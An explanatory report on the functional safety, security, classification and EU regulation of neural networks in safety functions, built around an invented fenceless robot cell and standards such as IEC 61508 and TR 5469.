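# Security and functional safety of AI applications: analysis, protection, testing and certification

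## Safety, security and what AI changes

Many machines, vehicles and medical devices now contain components that engineers have trained on data instead of programming rule by rule. Such a component may detect pedestrians in a camera image, flag a tumour on an X-ray or guide a robot arm, and people can get hurt when its output is wrong. The output may be wrong because a part broke, because the component was never good enough for the job, or because somebody deliberately caused the error. Engineers have long handled the first two causes under functional safety and the third under security. These disciplines have separate vocabularies, standards and tests, but both apply to an AI application that can injure someone.

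### Safety and security

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so German texts on the subject tend to begin by distinguishing the two meanings. The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a plan for future AI standards from the German standards bodies DIN and DKE, does this at the start of its safety chapter. *S2* (Menz, Hoepner and colleagues, 2015), a white paper from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, distinguishes them in two ways. The first is by effect, where safety keeps the system from harming its surroundings and security keeps the surroundings from harming the system. The second is by cause, where safety is protection against chance and error and security is protection against an adversary. Distinguishing by cause works better, because the effects look more and more alike once a power station or a car is connected to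 a network.

The cause matters in practice because an adversary adapts. Designers can allow in advance for lightning, a wrong operating mode or faulty integration. But a defence against a deliberate attack usually works only for a while, as Menz and colleagues point out, because methods of attack and protection keep overtaking each other.

The disciplines also depend on each other. At the end of 2014, the German Federal Office for Information Security disclosed a targeted attack on a steelworks, in which attackers entered through IT systems and disrupted the plant's operation. DIN and DKE describe a consensus among standards writers that a safety analysis assumes effective security and is valid only as long as that assumption holds. *Proven knowledge in new industrial security specifications*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, states that because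 protective components guard factory workers' life and health, manufacturers and operators must also prevent outsiders from manipulating those components.

### A robot cell

In one example, an industrial robot works in a factory cell without a fence. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers learned from examples) checks each image from a camera above the floor for a person inside the robot's area. If it detects one, a conventional controller stops the robot. People enter 10 times an hour to bring parts and take finished ones away. The stop function needs SIL 2, the second of four reliability grades. The builder can also add a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The scanner is independent of the camera, sharing neither sensor nor software with it, and contains no trained model.

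This cell is invented, but it closely resembles one in a Korean motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserts and solders cables on a live production line without physical fencing. A neural network uses distance measurements from a laser sensor in the corner to estimate which parts of the space are occupied. The robot slows down when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters an inner one. An operator comes by every 12 to 15 minutes, about half as often as in the invented cell. The run lasted 5 hours and 10 minutes, long enough for about 20 to 26 visits. That is enough to show that the arrangement can work on a real shop floor, but far too few visits to draw conclusions about rare failures.

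Other companies limit the network to an advisory role. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a camera unit observes where operators move and recommends where the protective zones should lie. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. An error in the camera unit can make a recommendation wrong, but the installed protective equipment keeps working as before. The participating companies would not otherwise have allowed the unit into an operating cell. The network in the invented cell has a more demanding role because its output determines whether the robot stops, and the role of an AI component largely determines what its builder must prove.

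### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic terms come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects them. It is the unaltered Indian edition of TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. *Harm* means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

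*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine to distinguish the terms. The rotating drum and the water are hazards. They hurt nobody unless the door opens while the machine is running, which is the *hazardous event*. The consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. In the robot cell, the hazard is the moving arm, and the hazardous event is a person within its reach while it moves.

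A *safety function* brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. One example is "stop the robot when a person enters its area", where the safe state is a robot at standstill. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. A steel fence protects people passively, so it belongs to technical safety in the wider sense. Under the order of priorities that TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508, a builder first tries to remove the hazard through design, for instance with a weaker and slower robot, then turns to guards and protective devices, and only then to warnings and instructions. Safety functions belong to the second step.

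### How a safety function fails

A *random hardware failure* happens when a part fails at a moment nobody can predict. For example, a solder joint cracks or an image sensor stops working. Engineers can still measure how often this happens across many similar parts and use the rate in calculations.

A *systematic failure* has a fixed cause in the design, the data or a procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing a part with another of the same type does not fix it. If a technician has swapped the addresses of two cameras, the cell monitors the wrong area of floor every day until someone corrects the setting. When safety functions consisted of relays and wires, safety engineers worried mostly about random failures. With software, their attention shifted to mistakes that people make during design and development.

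Harm can also come from *functional insufficiency*, where every part works as built and the code contains no mistakes, but the specification or the performance is not good enough. For example, a network that does well on people standing upright may miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet and report an empty floor. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. Its title mentions only road vehicles, but DIN and DKE consider part of its content usable beyond transport. They also wrote in 2022 that no procedure could reliably determine whether an object detector would detect a pedestrian in every case.

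The last two categories are hard to tell apart in a trained network because the failures look the same from the outside. If someone had labelled the training images of kneeling workers "no person", the failure would be systematic because it would have a fixed cause in the data. It would be an insufficiency if the labels were correct and the network still missed kneeling workers.

### Safety integrity levels

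How reliable must a safety function be? IEC 61508 has four grades for this, the *safety integrity levels* or SILs, with SIL 4 the strictest. For a function that people need less than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when called upon. For a function in more frequent or continuous use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. With 10 entries an hour, the robot cell clearly belongs to the second group. Lundteigen gives these limits:

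| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (about 114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (about 1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |

SIL 2 thus means a rate between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to stop the robot; one that stops the robot for no reason interrupts production but hurts nobody. At the upper limit, a single cell running day and night has one dangerous failure every 114 years on average, and a manufacturer with 1,000 such cells has almost nine a year. Somebody walks into a cell every six minutes on average, so there is little time to notice a failure before a person needs the function.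 The level applies to the whole safety function, so the camera, the computer, the controller and the robot's brakes have to share the limit.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, relate these figures to random hardware failures only. A systematic fault has no useful hourly rate because it has no effect until particular conditions arise, and then it causes a failure every time. IEC 61508 therefore handles systematic failures through prescribed methods, which get stricter as the level rises. For example, documentation of every development step is mandatory at all four levels, but the required effectiveness of this measure rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For software that a company writes from scratch, a strongly typed programming language is highly recommended at every level, while systematic checks of error-prone parts of the language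 appear in the table only from SIL 3. A function reaches its SIL only if it meets both the target for random hardware failures and the requirements for systematic failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand stress in a conference paper, so a very reliable camera with careless software does not qualify.

A neural network's errors fit badly into this scheme. They are systematic, since the same image gives the same wrong answer, but they look random across the varied images from a factory floor. The hourly limits were not meant for this kind of error, so comparing a network's error rate with them can show the size of the gap but cannot prove or disprove conformity. If people enter a robot's area 10 times an hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, one dangerous failure in a million hours, corresponds to one undetected entry in ten million. A network that missed one entering person in 1,000 would let somebody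 walk up to a moving robot about once every 100 hours, 10,000 times more often than that limit. In 2022, DIN and DKE held that integrity levels could not yet be applied meaningfully to AI at all, because the levels rest on long experience of which methods suffice for which level, and nobody had that experience with AI in safety-critical use.

### What security protects

Security specialists usually name three properties that an attacker may try to destroy. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed data or programs without authorisation, *availability* that they are there when needed, and *confidentiality* that only authorised people can read them. Integrity in this sense is easily confused with "safety integrity", which means the reliability of a safety function and has nothing to do with tampering.

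Confidentiality is often the first priority in an office, but in the robot cell the worst case is a loss of integrity. An attacker who replaces the live picture with a recording of an empty floor leaves the robot running next to a person. A loss of availability is less dangerous if the builder has designed the controller to stop the robot when images stop arriving, because the damage is then lost production. If the system ignores the missing images, the same loss becomes a safety problem. Leaked data injure nobody directly, but pictures of workers are sensitive and a leaked model helps attackers prepare the next attack. *Data security* covers all three properties, from data collection through training to operation.

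### Training, inference and attacks on the model

A neural network goes through two phases. During *training*, an algorithm shows it many examples, here images that people have labelled "person" or "no person", and measures the error with a formula called the loss function. The algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. During *inference*, when the network is in use, the parameters normally stay fixed and the network computes an output for each new image. The network cannot learn what is missing from the examples, and TR 5469 warns that it may learn imperfectly even what they contain.

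Each phase gives attackers an opening. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), has published a common vocabulary for these attacks.

- **Evasion** takes place during inference. The attacker crafts an input, called an adversarial example, so that the trained model gives a wrong output. In the cell this could be a printed pattern on a jacket that makes the network report an empty floor.
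- **Data poisoning** takes place before or during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular sign is in view.
- **Model theft** means copying the model, either by taking the file or by sending it many inputs and training an imitation on the answers. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* lists it under the name of model extraction.

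Model theft does more than commercial harm, because an attacker can use the stolen copy to test adversarial examples in private until one works. The copy need not be exact, since adversarial examples that fool one network often also work on networks with a different design.

### What AI changes

In conventional safety software, an assessor can check every step from a written requirement to the components that carry it out. Lundteigen gives the example of a reactor that must shut down at high pressure. The design documents link this requirement to a numbered pressure sensor, then to the node, rack, card and channel that carry its signal, and finally to the valve that closes.

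A developer can specify that the robot must stop when a person enters the cell, but nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixels, which is why a neural network is used. The training images and the loss function take the place of the specification. They contain no individual statements to which a behaviour can be traced, so a tester has much less to verify against. Corrections also interfere with one another. If the developer adds images of kneeling workers to fix one weakness, training also changes parameters that help detect people carrying boxes, so nobody can examine each fix separately, as is usual with conventional safety measures. Testing based on the program's structure also helps little. In ordinary code, a tester can make sure that every branch has run at least once, and the branches roughly correspond to the cases in the specification, but the arithmetic inside a network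 does not.

Engineers faced a similar problem when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many safety specialists distrusted them because software was less transparent than relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. The profession responded by prescribing how people must specify, write and check software. This approach relies on a written specification, which a trained network lacks. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI, because properties such as a correct specification, understandability and predictable behaviour are so hard to achieve with it. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute say more mildly that they find no usable information on AI in the standard. Under either reading, builders have no recognised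 set of methods to follow.

AI changes security just as fundamentally. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first kind breaks the software. In a buffer overflow, for instance, the attacker sends more data than the program has reserved room for, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, and the program crashes or runs the attacker's commands. Established security standards cover such attacks, and the remedy is to correct the faulty code. The second kind makes the model produce a wrong result even though the program runs exactly as its developers wrote it. An attacker wearing the printed jacket needs no software bug, password or access to the network cable. There is no faulty code to correct, and the usual standards and good practice are not enough for inputs of this kind.

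Adversarial examples are carefully computed, but a hardware fault or ordinary image noise can trigger the same weaknesses and shift a model's output considerably. A weakness that a security team discovers therefore belongs in the safety analysis as well. However, properties that make a model resilient to attack can conflict with those that functional safety needs. For example, a filter that smooths each image to remove an adversarial pattern might also remove a worker's hand at the edge of the picture.

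## Deciding what role the AI plays in a safety function

A neural network that stops a robot needs far stronger proof than one that counts finished parts in the same factory. Clause 6 of TR 5469, the ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI components by *usage level* and *technology class*. Usage level describes how the component can affect a safety function. Technology class describes how far known methods can show that the technology is dependable.

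The scheme arose from uncertainty about whether IEC 61508 allows AI at all. According to slides in the IET's *Assurance in a connected world*, the team that maintains the software part of the standard agreed in July 2019 to clarify at least whether AI was banned, and to prepare guidance if it was not. The team then approached the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and TR 5469 appeared in January 2024. As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements. However, Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other outsiders also treat such informative documents as the profession's view of good practice.

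### Usage levels

At level A, the AI runs inside the safety-related system. **A1** applies when it can make the decision automatically, as when the network in the robot cell detects a person and the robot stops. **A2** applies when it cannot, for example when a network checks the camera lens for dirt and alerts maintenance staff, while a conventional program controls the stop. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If nothing else in the cell can detect a dirty lens, a missed smear may leave the robot running next to someone the camera cannot see, and A2 then understates how much depends on the network.

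Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development. The usage is **B1** if the function they develop with it can make decisions automatically, such as when an AI tool writes the program that decides when the robot stops. The tool never runs in the factory, but its errors may end up in the program that does. The usage is **B2** if the function can't make decisions automatically, as with a tool that suggests extra test images to an engineer. The camera unit that recommends protective zones for a safety engineer to review also fits B2 fairly well.

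At level **C**, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act. Planning software in the robot cell might group deliveries so that people enter 5 times an hour instead of 10. The level also includes AI that clearly adds protection, as long as the risk would stay acceptable if the AI failed.

At level **D**, the AI has no effect on the safety function because the builder has separated the two and controls what the AI can do. A simple example is a network that inspects solder joints on its own computer, with no connection to the stop circuit. The AI and the safety function can also share a computer if a hypervisor, a program that divides one machine into isolated virtual ones, keeps them apart.

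### Technology classes

Technology belongs to **class I** if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A linear formula that estimates the robot's braking distance from its speed and load would qualify. The formula can still be class I if a learning algorithm found its coefficients, provided engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards.

In **class II**, existing standards cover only part of what is necessary, but additional methods can cover the rest. The network in the robot cell belongs here if its builder can find such methods. In **class III**, no known methods would be sufficient. TR 5469 gives no example, but a single network that turns camera images directly into motor commands probably belongs here. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends against such end-to-end designs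 but would allow machine learning in individual components. Most safety techniques depend on dividing a system into parts with separate functions, which an end-to-end network doesn't have.

One AI component usually contains elements from several classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code, while the trained network running on them is class II or III. An assessor who has approved the library therefore still does not know whether the network recognises a kneeling worker.

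TR 5469 combines levels and classes roughly as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements for that level | No sufficient methods known in 2024 | No |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

The original table has a separate row for each level, but the entries from A1 to C are the same, so it does not show how much less evidence level C needs than A1. The additional requirements are supposed to vary with the level, and builders have to work them out from the later clauses and the examples. The table does show that class III technology has no accepted route at any level except D, so even a network that only influences how often the safety function acts needs adequate methods to support it.

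The last column follows from how safety engineers gather evidence. A test result applies to the version the engineers tested, and a network that keeps learning moves away from that version. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, acknowledges that continuous learning helps when conditions change slowly. But an assessor would have to establish that every change the system could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. A builder at levels A to C can still collect new images and retrain the network offline, but must then verify the new version. TR 5469 is less strict in its discussion of automation, which calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses self-changing systems at levels A to C. But the footnotes to its table are unambiguous, so a builder would be unwise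 to rely on the softer passage.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

For class II, the builder needs a way to find the additional requirements. Clause 7 of TR 5469 provides one, the *three-stage realization principle*. It divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) and the processing that generates outputs (which includes inference). As a diagram by Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, shows, the builder works through the same steps at each stage:

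1. Choose the properties the stage should have, such as robustness.
2. Break each property down into topics, usually in the form of questions.
3. Find methods that deal with those topics.
4. Set criteria for accepting the results, with thresholds where possible.

The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable under a principle that does not depend on the technology. One such principle is ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the system it replaces.

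TR 5469 applies the method to a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far away everything in view is. Conventional software turns the result into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at level A1 and in class II. The warehouse robot is so similar to the robot cell that the cell's builder could start from the same list of properties.

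For **data acquisition**, one of these properties is *specifiability*, which here means being able to state what the data must contain. The cell's builder would have to decide which postures, clothing and lighting the images should cover. A criterion might be a minimum number of images for each combination, including people kneeling behind pallets.

For **knowledge induction**, the labels matter as well. In a car example from TR 5469, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third person re-annotates a random 10 per cent. The builder of the cell could do the same with the outlines of people and set a limit on how often the annotators may disagree.

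In the warehouse example, the criteria for **generating outputs** concern *verifiability*, which covers what counts as a correct output for a given input, what range of inputs the test must cover and when verification is complete. They include performance measures for pixels, single images, sequences of images and the whole data set, along with stopping rules that the testers set in advance. The choice of measure matters because two networks could have the same error rate per image but affect safety differently. One might miss a person in one image and find them in the next, so that the robot stops a fraction of a second late, while the other might miss the same person in every image from the edge of the cell to the arm, so that the robot does not stop at all.

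The example lists six properties but analyses only one in detail, and it names types of measure but gives no thresholds. It provides a good set of questions for a builder, who still has to justify every number.

### The robot cell in three roles

The same camera and network can have very different roles in the cell, and the evidence changes accordingly.

| Role of the network | Usage level | What the builder mainly has to prove |
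|---|---|---|
| It alone triggers the stop | A1 | The network detects people reliably enough for SIL 2 |
| It warns early, and the laser scanner triggers the stop | C | The scanner function meets SIL 2 without help from the network |
| It optimises the robot's speed behind a separation | D | The network cannot affect the stop function |

**The network triggers the stop.** This is the hardest case. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) suggests reserving part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the AI's errors. Suppose the network gets half of the SIL 2 limit, and the camera, controller and brakes share the other half. With 10 entries an hour, the network can then miss at most one person in 20 million entries. To be 95 per cent confident of this from operating experience alone, the builder needs about 60 million entries without a miss. One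 cell running day and night would take almost 700 years to record that many. A thousand cells would take about eight months, if nobody changed the network and the entries were typical of later ones.

Braband and Schäbe also think that much failure-free operation is hard to accumulate, so they want assessors to analyse the model itself. Their proposal departs from IEC 61508, which sets no failure rate for software errors, but it has the advantage of giving the network a definite target. The calculation depends on the data representing the factory floor, so a new type of reflective jacket could invalidate it.

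**The network warns early.** The network sounds a tone or slows the robot when somebody approaches, and the scanner stops the robot if the person keeps walking. The builder can use an established type of protective device for the stop, and it matters much less whether the network recognises every person. The network must still be unable to block or delay the scanner's signal, and as a class II component at level C it needs its own set of additional requirements.

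A builder can easily leave level C without noticing. Suppose that nine out of ten people turn back when they hear the tone, so the scanner has to act once an hour instead of 10 times. If the risk assessment is based on the lower figure, a network failure raises the risk above the accepted level. The safety case then depends on the network, which no longer just adds protection. The safe course is to assess the scanner for all 10 entries an hour and treat the warning as extra protection.

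**The network optimises speed.** A faster robot takes longer to stop, so the network can affect safety even though it does not deal with people. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres if the robot stops in 0.5 seconds, but almost 1.3 metres if the network raises the speed and stopping takes 0.8 seconds. In the second case, the person may reach the arm while it is still moving and get hurt, even though the scanner worked perfectly. Level D is therefore justified only if a conventional device caps the speed at the value the engineers used to calculate the scanner's distance. With that cap in place, the builder does not have to prove anything about the quality of the network's suggestions, and the network may keep learning during operation.

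### Where the classification is open to dispute

The border between classes II and III depends on whether adequate methods exist, and experts disagree on this. The car example in TR 5469 puts a camera network in class II, although one of the example's open questions is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. An assessor who shares DIN and DKE's doubts about proving pedestrian detection would put the same network in class III, while one who accepts a statistical argument with some remaining uncertainty would choose class II. TR 5469 does not resolve this disagreement because it does not define how completely a method has to satisfy a property.

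This disagreement will matter more once the third edition of IEC 61508-1 is in force. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope, which uses the classes. The standard would apply to class I software directly and to class II software together with TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. The scope offers no such route for class III software, so an assessor who moves a network from class II to class III would leave its builder without a route through the standard. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's 2026 project entry under the same title.

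Some systems do not fit TR 5469's description of AI. Ladkin gives the example of NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft on which a neural network adjusted the flight controls so that the pilot could keep control after damage to the control surfaces. He argues that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that other software consults, whereas this network helped to steer the aircraft. This part of his argument is weaker than he presents it, because the wording he quotes differs from the published text and he concedes that TR 5469 gives a prediction as only one example of an output. But his example does reveal a gap in the usage levels. A controller that adapts in flight is useful because it learns during operation, and the table excludes such learning wherever the AI can affect a safety function.

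Level D has a different weakness, because it depends on a separation that an attacker may breach. Suppose the speed optimiser has an internet connection for updates, and an attacker uses it to reach the device that caps the speed, then raises the limit. No component has failed, and the network's program may be unchanged since the assessment. But its output can now make the robot too fast for the scanner, so the network no longer meets the definition of level D. Level D also lets the network learn during operation, which adds to the risk because an attacker can also feed it misleading data.

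The classification therefore depends on security. TR 5469 states that it does not cover the control of malicious action from a cyber threat. The draft scope from BSI requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but leaves the security measures to other standards. Whenever a technician adds remote access to the robot cell or changes the connection between the optimiser and the controller, someone therefore has to recheck the usage level that the builder determined before delivery.

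### Whether AI belongs in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives critics of AI some support. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the standard's software part lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe read this entry as concerning AI that reacts to faults in a control system and makes the system unpredictable, and not as ruling out AI that is part of the intended function from the start. This reading is plausible because the standard lists the technique next to dynamic reconfiguration. It removes an objection to AI but does not supply the missing methods. *AI at work* (2021) recounts that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI still referred builders to classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions.

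The main argument for keeping AI out of a safety function is that simple systems are easier to get right. An engineer can examine a light barrier and see how it fails, but nobody can do this with millions of learned parameters. Chambers (2025), who has 50 years of experience in the field, argues in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a safety engineers' mailing list discussion, that attempts to write functional safety standards for AI-driven vehicle guidance are fruitless because not even the developers fully understand how the guidance works. For the highest integrity levels, he thinks the most effective measure is to remove the AI.

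Accidents give this view some support. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the system detected her but kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic brake, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. The accident is evidence against relying on a learned classifier, but it is at least as strong evidence against switching off another protection, which a builder can avoid without giving up AI.

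Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, also sees a risk in leaving AI out. If an accident happened today, he would expect people to ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. At some point, he might instead have to explain why he hadn't used AI when it would have prevented the accident. He reports that some people think this point will never come, while others think it already has for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's. He also criticizes people who put data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. Adelard sees similar potential in nuclear plants, where AI could help predict equipment failures and robots could enter areas that are dangerous for people.

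Neither engineer gives figures on lives lost or saved, so their exchange cannot settle the question. The answer also depends on what else could perform the safety function. A laser scanner can detect a leg crossing a line without recognizing a person, so there is little reason to rely on a network alone to stop the robot. A car has to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow at a distance, and without learned recognition it may be unable to protect the pedestrian.

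Even in the robot cell, the network could add protection. A scanner that sweeps its beam just above the floor cannot detect an arm reaching over the beam, but the network might detect it in a camera image. The builder can use the camera as extra protection at level C and prevent some injuries that the scanner would not. But if the risk assessment depends on the camera to detect the arm, detecting it is a safety function at level A1, and the network needs the corresponding proof.

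## Finding the laws and standards that apply

Once the usage level has established how much a builder has to prove about a network, the builder still needs to know who can demand the proof and which documents count. In the European Union, three laws matter most for AI in machines: the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In July 2026, a fourth law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first two and moved most of the rules for AI in machinery from one to the other, so earlier guidance is often out of date.

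### What binds and what only advises

An EU regulation binds manufacturers directly in every member state, but it describes its goals in general terms. European standards organisations, mainly CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write *harmonised standards* that supply the technical detail. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another solution but has to prove it is adequate. Where no suitable standard exists, the Commission can adopt *common specifications* with the same effect.

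Everything else is advice. Following IEC 61508, for example, creates no presumption under EU law unless the Official Journal lists a European version for the law in question, though a contract can still oblige a supplier to follow the standard. The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is also only advice. In April, members of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, asked whether the guide could impose binding requirements. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from IBF Solutions, an Austrian maker of compliance software, the guide can't do so but will be very important in interpreting the law.

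These are the main dates:

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities (date set in 2024) |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as biometric identification |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products; latest date for matching rules in the Machinery Regulation |

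### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It covers industrial robots and most other powered machines, but not cars or aircraft, which have their own laws. A company that assembles a robot cell for its own factory counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties as one that sells cells.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III concerns *protection against corruption*. Corruption here means unwanted changes to hardware, software or data, accidental or deliberate. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer has to identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them adequately. The machine must also be able to show which safety-relevant software it is running, and it must collect evidence when anyone changes that software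 or its configuration. In the robot cell, the critical data would include the network's parameter file and the settings that define the floor area the camera monitors.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload, so that an authority can check it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The regulation therefore allows learning during operation only within limits that the manufacturer has shown to be safe.

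Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must meet further requirements. They must not act outside their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from behaviour the machine is intended to develop later. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. For a cell that people enter 10 times an hour, day and night, that is about 87,600 entries. It is unclear from the text whether a record of each output is enough or whether the manufacturer must also keep the images, which would show workers and so raise data protection questions.

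The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the machine must come as close to them as possible. This general principle could become important for neural networks. A manufacturer might cite it to defend a network that sometimes misses a kneeling worker. The argument would be weak in the robot cell, because a laser scanner can protect the worker and is part of the state of the art.

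Several manufacturers' associations first wanted to postpone both the AI and the cybersecurity provisions of the Machinery Regulation, then dropped the AI part without giving reasons, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), the associations proposed moving the cybersecurity provisions to 11 December 2027, the date of the Cyber Resilience Act, to avoid doing the same work twice. They put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per platform architecture and complained that the standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that manufacturers had known about the hazards of remote access since the 2006 directive, and that unwilling companies would not use the extra time. This reply does not address the complaint about missing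 standards, which has proved largely justified. The Digital Omnibus nevertheless left the date of 20 January 2027 unchanged.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Article 15 contains the technical requirements most relevant here, and the Omnibus did not amend it.

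**Accuracy** must reach an appropriate level and stay there throughout the system's life. The provider must state that level and how it is measured in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no figures, so a provider who claims 99 per cent accuracy must still explain why that is enough.

**Robustness** means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Under the article, one way to achieve it is redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become training data and make later outputs worse.

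**Cybersecurity** means resilience to outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This makes Article 15 more specific than the Machinery Regulation, which does not mention attacks on a trained model. The provider still decides which measures are appropriate, and harmonised standards are supposed to help with this.

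The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the international law firm Osborne Clarke, is convenient to work from because it shows the additions in green and the deletions in red.

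Besides the postponement, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act applies in full to high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product's own law has to supply the technical requirements. Article 15 will therefore not apply directly to the robot cell, although it will apply to a network that flags tumours on an X-ray if that network is high-risk.

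The requirements should remain in place after the move. The Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by *delegated act*, a law that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and Council. These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, concludes that a machine manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

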